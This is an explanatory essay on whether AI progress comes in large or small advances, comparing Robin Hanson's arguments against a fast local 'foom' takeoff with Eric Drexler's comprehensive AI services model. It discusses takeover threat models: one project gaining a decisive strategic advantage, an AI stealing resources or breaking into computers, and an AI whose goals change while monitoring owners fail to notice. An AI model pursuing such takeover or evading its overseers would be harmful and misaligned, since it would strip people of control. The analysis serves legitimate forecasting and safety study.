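# Lumpiness of AI progress in Robin Hanson's forecasts and Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services

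## What lumpy progress means, and what a decisive advantage would be

In forecasts of artificial intelligence, progress is lumpy if most of it comes from a few large advances, and smooth if it builds up from many small ones. The distinction matters because of an old worry that one project might find something so powerful that it leaves every other project behind, and then every government. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2008 that AI advances through many small, widely shared innovations, so no single project is likely to outgrow the rest of the world. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his earlier writing on nanotechnology, argued in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that many separate services, each doing a bounded task, can together supply general intelligence without a single agent at the centre.

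Hanson worked out much of his position in an online debate in late 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought that one machine might improve itself very quickly and take over. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange, and "foom" became the usual nickname for that scenario. Drexler's report came a decade later. In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), Peter McCluskey wrote that the report mainly aimed to offer a different way of thinking about AI risk from the one that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had promoted. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson called Drexler's a "somewhat similar anti-lumpiness argument", but added that it was about the lumpiness of tasks, while his own was about the lumpiness of innovation.

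### Two kinds of lumpiness

Innovation lumpiness is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. Issawiki's *Lumpiness*, a page of notes on Hanson's usage, rightly points out that it is unclear how uneven a distribution has to be to count as lumpy. Hanson described the extreme case in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. If progress were "maximally lumpy", all of advanced AI would arrive at once. With an average wait of two centuries and no year likelier than another, there would be a half-percent chance of it arriving next year, which Hanson agreed is high enough to justify preparing now. If progress comes in small pieces, the arrival date varies much less around the average, and people can see roughly how far along they are. So lumpiness affects how much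 warning the world gets, as well as how far one team can get ahead.

Task lumpiness is the degree to which one system does a wide set of tasks much better than many separate systems would. Hanson drew the idea from objections by Drexler's critics. He described a "big lumpy service" as one that does a large set of tasks, would lose a lot of efficiency if broken up, and has a scope wide enough that people should fear what it might do with the wrong values. Only the last condition concerns danger. A payroll package, for example, may bundle dozens of jobs that belong together without giving people reason to fear it.

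Either kind of lumpiness can occur without the other. One large discovery, such as a much better way of training AI systems, could improve ten thousand separate services in the same month. Ten thousand small improvements could also all go into one enormous system that does everything better than specialised rivals. Evidence about the size of innovations therefore does not settle how many systems will do the work, or vice versa.

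### Jumps in capability

A discontinuity is a sudden jump in measured capability above its earlier trend, whatever the size of the innovations behind it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do roughly the full range of human mental work) measures a jump by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. AI Impacts (2019) calculates this by converting the gain since the last data point into years at the old rate, then subtracting the years that actually passed. If a score had been rising two points a year and then rose thirty in one year, the discontinuity would be fourteen years. The group calls a jump of ten years "substantial" and one of a hundred years "large".

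On this measure, the ratings of chess programs jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of earlier progress. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* gives the group's figure for nuclear weapons, which was about 6,000 years of earlier progress in the relative effectiveness of explosives. Jumps anywhere near that large are rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) reports that after several years of looking, the group had found ten events that each clearly exceeded a century's worth of earlier progress on some interesting metric, along with 53 smaller or less certain ones.

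The measure doesn't show what causes a jump, and discussions of lumpiness often go wrong on this point. Small innovations can produce a jump. If a machine is missing a hundred gears, adding the first ninety-nine does nothing visible, and adding the hundredth makes it run. Issawiki describes this case, where every insight is small but capability leaps when the total crosses a threshold. AI Impacts gives half of a word processor as an example of a precursor that is no use to anyone. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), Hanson also wrote that a system might pull ahead by reaching a natural threshold or an economy of scale, with no big innovation in its design. Conversely, as Hanson pointed out to AI Impacts, a large idea may need years of small complementary ones before it works well, so measured capability climbs gradually even though the original insight was a big lump.

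Progress can be smooth and still very fast. If AI helps to build better AI, the time between advances may shrink only slightly with each one. AI Impacts therefore does not count such a feedback loop as a discontinuity in the strict sense, though people living through it might not care about the difference. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* similarly argues that progress from very powerful to incredibly powerful AI can be continuous without taking years.

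### Fast growth and concentrated growth

In a local takeoff, or foom, one initially small AI project grows within weeks or months to outmatch the rest of the world. A global takeoff is very fast growth spread over many projects, firms and countries. Hanson described a local takeoff as taking "a weekend" in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013) and "hours to months" in his 2017 post. In each version, the project and its AI start with resources that are tiny on a global scale and become more effective than all other people and machines combined at one key task or more. Hanson named stealing resources and innovating as two such tasks, either of which would be enough.

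Hanson is foom's best-known critic, but he still expects rapid change. In 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he predicted a break with the past more dramatic than the farming and industrial revolutions, with machine intelligence as its likely cause. The critique *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later statement in which he predicts that the world economy will enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months or faster. It now doubles about every fifteen years, or grows a little under 5 percent a year. If "every few months" means every three, it would grow sixteenfold a year after the transition.

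Growth can be this fast without anyone taking over. If a firm produces one ten-thousandth of world output and every firm doubles its output each quarter, the firm produces sixteen times as much after a year, but its share is unchanged. To reach half of world output, it would have to double about thirteen more times than the rest of the world, and a forecast of rapid growth gives no reason to expect that. Hanson argued in his 2017 post that to believe in foom, one must believe that a single small team will improve much faster than the rest of a world of smart machines, not just that such a world will innovate much faster than ours. History gives him some support. He recognises three great accelerations, the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry, and *Foom Debate, Again* observes that each spread its gains more equally than the one before. Three cases are a small sample, though, and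 he called the lesson "weak" himself.

### What counts as decisive

The winner of a local takeoff would gain what is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The term comes from Bostrom, who defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to the book's chapter on the subject, Katja Grace (2014) distinguishes the question of whether anyone would gain such an advantage from Bostrom's further question of whether the holder would use it to form a "singleton", a single global decision-maker strong enough to solve every major coordination problem.

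A decisive strategic advantage is hard to achieve, and what it requires changes over time. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may require much more than the power to destroy. Grace noted that all the copies of one AI program could together outperform humanity without conferring such an advantage, because different owners might control the copies. The holder could also be a group of people using AI. Drexler, in a remark recorded in Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, found it extremely implausible that high-level AI would arrive before AI capabilities that some group could use to decisive effect.

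Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a guest note to Grace's guide, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. A commenter objected that the project could aim at a smaller target, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or could steal wealth instead of making it. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a suddenly dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize everyone else's. His estimate is based on producing wealth rather than stealing it, so it is less applicable to a system that is especially good at breaking into other people's computers.

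In Bostrom's account, rapid growth can turn an ordinary head start into a decisive lead. In the historical cases he looked at, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A six-month head start amounts to a lead of about 2 percent at today's rate of growth, but a factor of 64 if capability doubles every month. The lead would be smaller if rivals also learned and copied faster in a faster world, because the delay would then be shorter than six months. A decisive advantage of this kind doesn't require a jump in the trend. In Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, the row for the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo combines a decisive advantage with no discontinuity.

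### An illustration with two teams

A made-up example helps separate the effect of lumpiness from the effect of sharing. Two equal teams divide 10 units of progress. The units are on a natural-log scale, so one unit multiplies a team's capability by about 2.7 and a hundredth of a unit adds about 1 percent. A coin flip decides which team gets each innovation, and at first neither team learns anything from the other.

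If the progress comes as 1,000 innovations of size 0.01, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. The typical gap between the teams (one standard deviation) is the size of an innovation times the square root of the number of innovations. That is 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.32 units, which makes the luckier team about 1.4 times as capable as the other. Even a three-standard-deviation streak of luck makes it only 2.6 times as capable. If the same 10 units come as 10 innovations of size 1, the typical gap is √10, or 3.2 units, and the luckier team is about 24 times as capable. In roughly one run in nine, a team wins at least eight of the ten flips and ends up 400 or more times as capable as its rival.

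If nine-tenths of the innovations reach both teams through sale, publication, copying or staff who change jobs, only the remaining tenth can put one team ahead of the other.

| How the 10 units arrive | Typical lead, nothing shared | Typical lead, nine-tenths shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 innovations of size 0.01 | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 10 innovations of size 1 | 24 times | 2.7 times |

Sharing innovations limits a team's lead whether the innovations are large or small. In this model the typical gap is √(10 × *s* × *u*), where *s* is the size of each innovation and *u* is the fraction that stays private, so cutting the private fraction to a tenth narrows the gap as much as making every innovation ten times smaller. A forecaster who is wrong about lumpiness could therefore still be right that no team gets far ahead, if ideas leak quickly enough. Sharing also makes both teams stronger.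 The average team finishes with 9.5 units instead of 5, which makes it about 90 times as capable. A team that wants to be rich should therefore welcome sharing, though it might not if its goal were to rule.

The model leaves out that real projects start with unequal resources, that there are more than two of them, and that innovations vary in size within a field. It also has no thresholds, because each unit of progress multiplies a team's capability by the same factor, however many units the team already holds. Hanson listed many of the missing influences in a 2008 post, "Friendliness Factors", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted. "Lumpy Design" and "Info Leaks" are separate items on that list, as they are in the example. The list also includes "Cumulative Advantage", the tendency of earlier wins to help a competitor win again.

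The coin model's most serious omission is cumulative advantage. Small innovations cancel out in it only because the coin is fair on every flip, however far ahead one team is. If the coin favours whichever team is ahead, even a thousand small innovations can go mostly to one team. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list and replied that he put most of his attention on cumulative advantage and on "recursivity", his word for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

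## Hanson's case: many small innovations, widely shared

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with a post on 12 November, the first in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky. He asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists considering a firm called UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, and these relations can form loops, in which A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. UberTool believes it has found a set of tools with unusually short and strong loops. It plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of mutual improvement, keeping the main results to itself, until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

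He accepted that such loops exist, since they contribute to ordinary growth. But they usually run out quickly, and he thought they had changed the world economy's growth rate at most three times.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. He saw earlier than almost anyone what computers could do, and his skilled team worked for years on tools for making better tools. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. The tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much,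 because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but for a different reason: a team that creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses gains just half a percent when it becomes 50 percent better at its work. By his reasoning, an AI project that did nearly all of its own development would avoid this problem. Hanson's account implies that the project would still fall short because it would lack the thousands of small insights that other people had. Engelbart's team ran out of money, but this single case is not enough to show which of them was right.

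### Fifteen influences on a winner's lead

On 16 November, in "Friendliness Factors", Hanson turned from one firm to several and listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best product beats the others, using lawnmowers and cell phones as examples. He didn't group the factors, but they fall into four groups.

| Subject | Hanson's factors | Effect on the winner's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Size of design steps | Lumpy Design | Larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices |
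| Sharing and trade | Interdependence, Info Leaks, Shared Standards, Legal Barriers, Sharing Deals | Smaller when firms supply and copy each other; larger when the law prevents sharing |
| Resources and early wins | Resource Variance, Cumulative Advantage, Grab It First, Competitor Effort | Larger when firms start unequal, when winning helps a firm to win again, or when the contest runs for longer |
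| The field and the market | Competitor Count, Niche Density, Quality Sensitivity, Network Effects, Anti-Trust | Mixed: with more competitors, for example, the best firm beats the runner-up by less but the average firm by more |

Lumpiness is one of fifteen factors, and five of the others concern sharing or trade. Hanson also used sharing to explain the historical record. The form of life that now covers the Earth seems to have eliminated every rival, while farming and industry left far more room for latecomers. He attributed the difference mainly to information becoming "much leakier", partly because people had come to share more standards. Farming and industry were among the most disruptive innovations, so on his account a very large change need not produce one dominant winner.

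### Self-sufficiency

Hanson had been working on the trade half of the argument since his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky" (autarky is economic self-sufficiency). He posted selections from it during his debate with Yudkowsky, and the published debate includes them. He thought futurists kept imagining self-sufficient things, such as space colonies that supply all their own materials. One of the futurists he criticized was Drexler, whose designs for molecular manufacturing had a single device doing the work of an entire supply chain, including quality control and waste management.

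Hanson argued that a local takeoff requires the same kind of independence. Progress in some area of technology must depend only on advances in that area, which a small group can keep producing at will, and must be enough by itself to take over the world. He expected the opposite, arguing that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but so were small groups that traded, which remained far ahead. He wrote that software might collectively become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass for human in conversation. Drexler's later report developed a similar picture at length.

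Yudkowsky pointed to computers as a counterexample. Sending information is extremely cheap, yet a typical computer does hard calculations on its own general processor and graphics chip instead of sending them to distant specialised machines. Hanson replied that computing and manufacturing had each adapted to present conditions, and asked whether anyone knew what future conditions would favour. His reply is fair, but it also weakens his own case, because if nobody knows how self-sufficient future producers will be, he can't be sure that an AI project will have to trade.

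### Content and architecture

By December the debate had narrowed to what makes a mind capable. Hanson defined a system's content as its small modular features, and its architecture as its most important and least modular ones. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and common standards let developers use each other's content, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. If a few discoveries about architecture matter most, one project might make them and get far ahead of the others.

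Hanson based his case for the importance of content, or accumulated knowledge, mainly on the work of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Yudkowsky had written that Lenat's program Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. Hanson reported in "I Heart Cyc" that Lenat himself had concluded from Eurisko that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat therefore started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable, and noted that if architecture was overrated, a takeoff based on architecture was less plausible. Yudkowsky thought Cyc held almost no real knowledge, just suggestive English names arranged in logical structures.

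Machines did not get their knowledge Lenat's way. In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text using a fairly general design, count heavily against that remark. They fit better with his comment under the same post that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of humanity's accumulated content, since the text they learn from is a large part of that content.

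In the same post, Hanson responded to Yudkowsky's claim that AI systems with different designs could not trade what they had learned, since each would store its concepts in its own form. He argued that new technologies nearly always begin in many different styles and later settle on one that seems obvious in hindsight, and that developers who stick with odd standards then tend to fall behind. He thought academic AI researchers neglected compatibility because they cared more about writing papers than about building real systems, and that commercial developers tried much harder to match standards.

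He also estimated how many insights a takeoff would need. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply its capability by about a million, which he called nowhere near enough. In "What Core Argument?" he put the required growth at over twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings. He reasoned that the world has roughly ten orders of magnitude of humans, so a system that could take it over must be about that much bigger than one human, and that it would presumably start out far less capable than one.

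Yudkowsky didn't accept Hanson's figure of sixty doublings. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, after which it would have to improve by two to six orders of magnitude, or about seven to twenty doublings, before it could develop advanced nanotechnology. More growth would follow. The twenty insights that Hanson had dismissed would therefore be enough for the stage before nanotechnology. Hanson was measuring something like total economic output, while Yudkowsky was measuring how much an AI must improve to invent one very powerful technology. If a project can win by inventing one thing, it needs far fewer than sixty doublings beforehand.

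Hanson was equally doubtful about mathematical models of self-improvement. A model with only two quantities that speed each other up, and no diminishing returns, can show growth accelerating to infinity. In real economies, he wrote, dozens of factors usually affect one another in this way, yet overall growth is still steady and exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A takeoff would need one feedback loop that is much stronger than everything that dampens it.

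In a 2010 post that the collection also reprints, he used cities to make the point. The land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how the city is organised, and nobody understands that organisation at a deep level. Cities work well by getting many details right, so nobody worries that some very clever people will find a mathematical theory of cities, design a perfect one, and use the trillions it earns to pay for better theories and eventually a war machine. Hanson thought minds were similar, with parts that depend on each other so intricately that a designer never knows enough to manage a vast redesign.

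### The five reasons of 2011

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live in 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. According to Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), the proposition was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon hold a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had held of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against it. Yudkowsky led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate, and Hanson led by 33 to 32 afterwards. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, and Hanson thought the result probably meant little because contrarians usually win such debates.

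Hanson first described what the proposition would require. One team would have to find a powerful insight into the architecture of thinking and build an AI around it. That AI would then have to find further insights more efficiently than all the other teams combined, even though those teams share their results. It would rebuild itself with each insight until, after a few weeks, it had gone from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world. He did not count the general advantages of computer chips over brains, since every competing team would have them too.

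He gave five reasons for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare:

1. Research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small advances. Innovations with a wide scope are rarer and usually need many small supporting ones, and intelligence covers basically all mental tasks.
2. Whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population. It only made that ability grow faster, and the same was true of farming and industry. Hanson inferred that any gains in brain architecture must have mainly helped people to spread innovations.
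3. Older AI researchers usually say that newly proposed architectures rearrange old ones.
4. Lenat, the author of the system whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected, had concluded that the main obstacle was content.
5. Most AI successes arrived when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. Most of the big recent ones came from combining many small contributions, as in Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program.

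The testimony of older researchers and Lenat is the weakest evidence, because they had not yet built a general AI and may not have been in a position to know whether a powerful idea remained undiscovered. Hanson acknowledged that Cyc still didn't learn fast despite all its content. The point about hardware is stronger, but if computing power drives progress, a project that can buy far more of it than its rivals might get ahead without any great insight.

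Another objection, from a commenter on the post, was that the first machine to surpass the best human researcher might have ten or a hundred times as many insights a week. Even if every insight were small, the machine's owner could build a large lead. Hanson's five reasons are about the size of insights, so they don't rule this out. To do so, he also needed to show that the owner's rivals would have similar machines or would soon learn what the first machine had found.

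### Modules, firms and nations

Hanson came closer to that problem in 2014, in his reply to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He described intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, each handling part of the work. To out-innovate the rest of the world across that range, a project would need much better versions of that many modules. Hanson thought this was far more innovation than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

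Hanson gave a fuller account of the module argument to staff of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, which is summarised in *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016). The more modules a system has, the less an improvement in any one of them is likely to raise its overall performance. Suppose a job passes through ten modules that each take a tenth of the time. Doubling the speed of one module shortens the job by 5 percent. With a thousand equal modules, it shortens the job by only 0.05 percent.

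Open Philanthropy, however, suggested that a few insights might produce an AI that learns very quickly how to get better in many areas. The finished system could be extremely complicated even if a small set of learning algorithms produced all its complexity. In the example, that would be like finding one change that speeds up all thousand modules. Hanson replied in 2014 that to be much better at learning, a project would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. The module argument therefore works only if learning is many skills, because if it is mostly one skill, the number of modules in the finished system doesn't show how many discoveries it took to build.

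Hanson mainly asked Bostrom how one project could innovate so much faster than everyone else, when the others were already trying as hard as they could. A team that improves a piece of software usually sells access to it, which pays for the team's next project and lets others build on the improvement. A team that keeps its work secret holds others back, but it also gives up the revenue it needs to grow. Better software may well help people write better software, but if it helps outsiders nearly as much as insiders, the project gains little advantage over the rest of the world.

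Hanson compared believing in foom to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000. Knowing only that "industry" was coming, that it would be powerful and that it involved iron and coal, this person might have imagined a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson also drew on his nine years as an AI researcher, in which he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another, but those years had ended two decades earlier and were no guide to the newer methods.

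In 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that recent computer progress at the board game Go had confirmed his predictions. Hanson replied by comparing firms with nations. A firm can often do well with a small, secretive team, and one innovation can greatly improve one of its products. A nation contains many such teams, so one innovation makes much less difference to it. A big nation that stopped sharing with other nations would badly hurt itself. Hanson thought a Go program had the narrow range of an ordinary software product, while an AI able to do almost every mental task that matters to an economy would have a range more like a nation's. He therefore expected such an AI to develop as nations do.

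The comparison with nations is partly circular. Nations grow steadily because many separate teams contribute to their growth. But an AI could have equally broad abilities without the work of as many teams if its builders had found a general method of learning.

Hanson then put his claim in statistical terms. Every innovation has a scope, a cost, a value, a team of some size, and some amount of sharing between that team and others. Experience with ordinary products and software shows how often each combination of these occurs, which is their joint distribution. Small teams that share little sometimes make valuable innovations, but rarely ones that are both very large and very general. If general AI follows the same distribution, a great many teams in many firms will build it, with a lot of sharing. People who expect a local takeoff have to think that AI follows a different distribution. Hanson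 invited them to show the difference by assembling a dataset of software projects, which would also let people estimate the chance of foom. He didn't offer such a dataset himself, so his account of the usual pattern rested on his own reading of the evidence.

Hanson's 2016 book about a future economy of emulated brains, *The Age of Em*, gives fifteen short arguments against a local takeoff, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in full in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson repeats the claims about architecture and hardware in some of them, and argues in others that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, or that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. None of the arguments is about how quickly competitors would copy a discovery, although the takeoff scenario in the book requires one team to keep its discovery secret for long enough.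 Muehlhauser considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of a local takeoff, but agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites don't support his claims as strongly as his wording implies.

### The argument in six premises

Taken together, Hanson's writings and interviews from 2008 to 2016 give the following argument.

1. Most technical progress comes from many small innovations, and large ones usually need small ones to support them. (Lumpiness)
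2. General intelligence takes a great deal of content spread over many modules, so a single insight seldom improves much of it. (Lumpiness)
3. The innovations behind general AI will resemble those behind other software in size, scope and secrecy. (Lumpiness and sharing)
4. Useful innovations reach competitors through sale, leaks, copying and common standards. (Sharing)
5. Every project depends on the rest of the world for most of what it uses, so isolation slows it down. (Trade)
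6. When AI helps people to improve AI, it helps the leader's rivals nearly as much as the leader. (Sharing)

If AI progress comes from many small innovations that are widely shared, a project that starts out small will not outgrow the rest of the world in weeks or months, however fast the world as a whole is growing.

As the example of the two teams showed, fast sharing limits a lead even when innovations are large, so Hanson's argument could still hold if he is wrong about lumpiness. A mistake about the sixth premise would be more serious. If a leader's private AI sped up only its own research, the leader could collect thousands of small advances that others don't have, even if premises 1 and 2 were true. Hanson gave the sixth premise less support than the rest. In 2014 he stated it as a condition, writing that "if" feedback worked nearly as strongly outside a project as inside, the project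 would gain little advantage.

Open Philanthropy's notes contain Hanson's best historical evidence on sharing and trade. Early humans gained a decisive advantage over other species, which could not copy human innovations or trade with humans. During the Industrial Revolution, Europeans were generally better than others at gaining new knowledge, but they still needed to trade with people who were better at other things. Their innovations spread as a result, and in Hanson's view Europe never gained a decisive advantage. He concluded that one AI could take over only if it could reach its goals without trading or cooperating with anyone. This condition is less reassuring if the AI can steal what it needs, and Hanson's own definition of foom includes becoming extremely good at theft.

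### What Hanson concedes

Hanson's forecast of much faster growth worldwide also appears in "Wrapping Up", one of the last posts in the 2008 exchange. He advised people to watch for a transition in the next century, lasting several years, to a growth rate two or three orders of magnitude higher. Yudkowsky replied that it was much easier to argue that AIs would not race ahead of each other than to argue that AIs as a group would not race ahead of humans. Hanson answered that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. This argument is independent of the one about lumpiness and sharing.

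Hanson never put the chance of a local takeoff at zero. In 2008 he estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 percent. In 2016 he repeated that the chance was not zero, but complained that foom had received too much attention for its importance.

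Hanson's largest exception was brain emulation. An emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. In 2008 Hanson guessed that emulations would arrive in two to six decades, before hand-coded AI of human level. An emulation that almost works isn't very useful, so adding the last missing piece could turn it into a complete worker. If running an emulation by then cost far less than a human wage, the group with the last piece could suddenly gain enormous wealth, even without a deep theory of intelligence. If computers were still expensive, emulated workers would replace human ones gradually as costs fell.

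In the same post, "Total Tech Wars", Hanson conceded that sharing depends on what people want. A winning group that saw itself in a total war might refuse to cooperate and instead use its breakthrough to gain an overwhelming military advantage. Others who expected this might feel forced to do the same. He urged people not to talk about new technologies as wars, since enough such talk could bring one about. His premises about sharing therefore apply better to firms that want profits and expect their competitors to want the same than to governments in an arms race.

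### From 2019 to 2023

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He saw the AI boom of that time as much like earlier ones, in which people had also pointed to impressive demonstrations. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten leading Go players, was a lump, but thought it was no bigger than others in the previous seventy years of computing. He relied on the judgment of experienced researchers, who he thought agreed fairly uniformly that human-level AI was not close.

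That forecast is part of the history of his views, but his case against foom doesn't depend on it, since human-level AI could arrive much sooner than he expected and still come from many firms at once. He also told AI Impacts that he might change his mind about intelligence if he saw big, lumpy innovations that had made a large difference to a system's performance. Evidence of important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates would especially influence him.

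Hanson returned to the subject in posts in May and June 2022 and in Richard Hanania's interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023), where he put the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world at less than 1 percent. In 2011 he had argued mostly about the architecture of minds, but now he began with history in general. Any one innovation, he argued, has usually made a modest difference to one region or industry, and any one organisation is a small part of the world. A venture that hardly anyone has noticed doesn't suddenly outgrow everything else. He called ordinary corporations superintelligences "of sorts" because they are far more capable than any individual and can improve themselves, and he pointed out that none has taken over the world.

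Hanson also argued that people put money wherever they can make improvements most cheaply, until a dollar earns about the same return everywhere. An investor who bought shares in the companies with the smartest staff would not beat the market, he reasoned, so extra intelligence does not seem to be a neglected route to rapid growth. This is good evidence about intelligence at its present price, but weaker evidence about a technology that suddenly makes intelligence very cheap.

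In an essay from around the same time, Hanson put the probability of the whole foom scenario at much less than 1 percent, because it combines several rare things: very lumpy advances, advances that improve a broad range of abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. How much the combination lowers the probability depends on whether these things tend to occur together, and a general method of self-improvement would probably be both lumpy and broad. If each had a 10 percent chance and they were independent, all three would occur together one time in a thousand. If every broad advance were also lumpy, the figure would be one in a hundred.

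The essay also added conditions that had played little part in his earlier reasoning. The system must become an agent that pursues its own goals, those goals must change radically as it grows, and the owners who test and monitor it must fail to notice. These conditions make a catastrophe less likely, but they don't affect whether one project could get far ahead, since its owners could use an obedient AI to dominate everyone else. His estimates from 2008 and 2023 look almost the same, but the later ones are for a scenario in which more events must happen.

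In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson also remarked that nearly all useful computer systems are specialised tools with no general goals about the future. He suggested that people worried about AI with goals could simply use AI that has none.

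## Drexler's case: general capability from many separate services

Hanson's suggestion that people could use AI that has no goals leaves open whether a collection of tools could do everything that one general mind could. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) tried to answer this with a model he called comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, in which general intelligence belongs to a pool of services as a whole. The report grew out of documents he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, mostly in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. Its forty short sections overlap a good deal, and his views on speed and power are scattered among them.

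Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client. The client may be a person who wants a letter translated, or another program that takes the location of the road's end as input. The set of services can become comprehensive because one of them is developing new services. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler (2019) wrote that the "C" in CAIS "does the work of" the "G" in AGI. He was arguing against the idea of what he called the AGI agent, a single system with general abilities that pursues goals in the world and keeps rewriting itself.

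### Improving AI without a self-improving machine

Drexler's main argument starts from the premise that advances in AI will let machines take over or speed up every human task, a little at a time. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so he concludes that machines will come to do or speed up every part of AI research.

Drexler's argument depends almost entirely on its first step, the assumption that machines will eventually do all human work. Anyone who doubts this can reject the argument there. But the people he was answering already believed in a machine that could redesign itself, and such a machine would have to be able to do AI research, so they can hardly object. They might still ask why that ability would come in separate pieces. Drexler answers that AI research already consists of loosely connected jobs, such as designing chips, writing training algorithms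 and building benchmarks, and that none of them requires a worker who can do everything.

Some of this automation had begun by 2017. Researchers were using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, to search for better neural network designs and training rules. People still had to choose the range of designs to search, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. Even so, a machine that quickly tests people's ideas speeds up research, which then produces better tools for testing.

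Drexler called this process "asymptotically recursive", meaning that automation can keep approaching completeness, with growing gains, even if it never gets there. The last few percent matter because an hour of human effort yields roughly ten times as many advances when people do a tenth of the work behind each one as when they do all of it, and a hundred times as many when they do a hundredth. Research may not speed up as much in calendar time, since it can still have to wait for computing power or slow experiments.

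### One new capability, from request to upgrade

Suppose a railway company wants to find cracks in old stone bridges from drone photographs, and no existing service does this well. Drexler describes each kind of work in the list, though the bridge example is invented.

1. A conversational service asks the company how small a crack it needs to find and how many false alarms it can tolerate. Another service, which predicts what people will approve of, warns that the photographs may show passengers.
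2. A matching service searches for existing systems that do similar work. It finds one that detects cracks in aircraft and one that separates stone from vegetation.
3. A development service combines parts of both, picks a training method and trains several candidate inspectors.
4. Other services look for photographs that fool the candidates, and the company's engineers judge the results.
5. The company installs the same fixed version of the best inspector in every drone.
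6. The drones send back their mistakes, and the development service uses all of them to train, test and release a better version.

So far this is ordinary software development with machines doing most of the jobs. It becomes recursive if the work in step 3 produces something more widely useful. Suppose the development service finds a way to train an inspector with a tenth as many labelled photographs. Once that method is in a shared library, other development services can use it, including those that build development services. The next request then takes less work, and so does the next improvement to the development services. The bridge inspector itself doesn't use the method, and no program has rewritten itself.

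The example relies on separating learning from performance. People usually learn and perform a task with the same brain, but Drexler points out that even they can perform without learning. An expert given a drug that blocks the formation of lasting memories could still solve hard problems. Separating the two was standard practice in AI when he wrote, since each released version can be a fixed piece of software.

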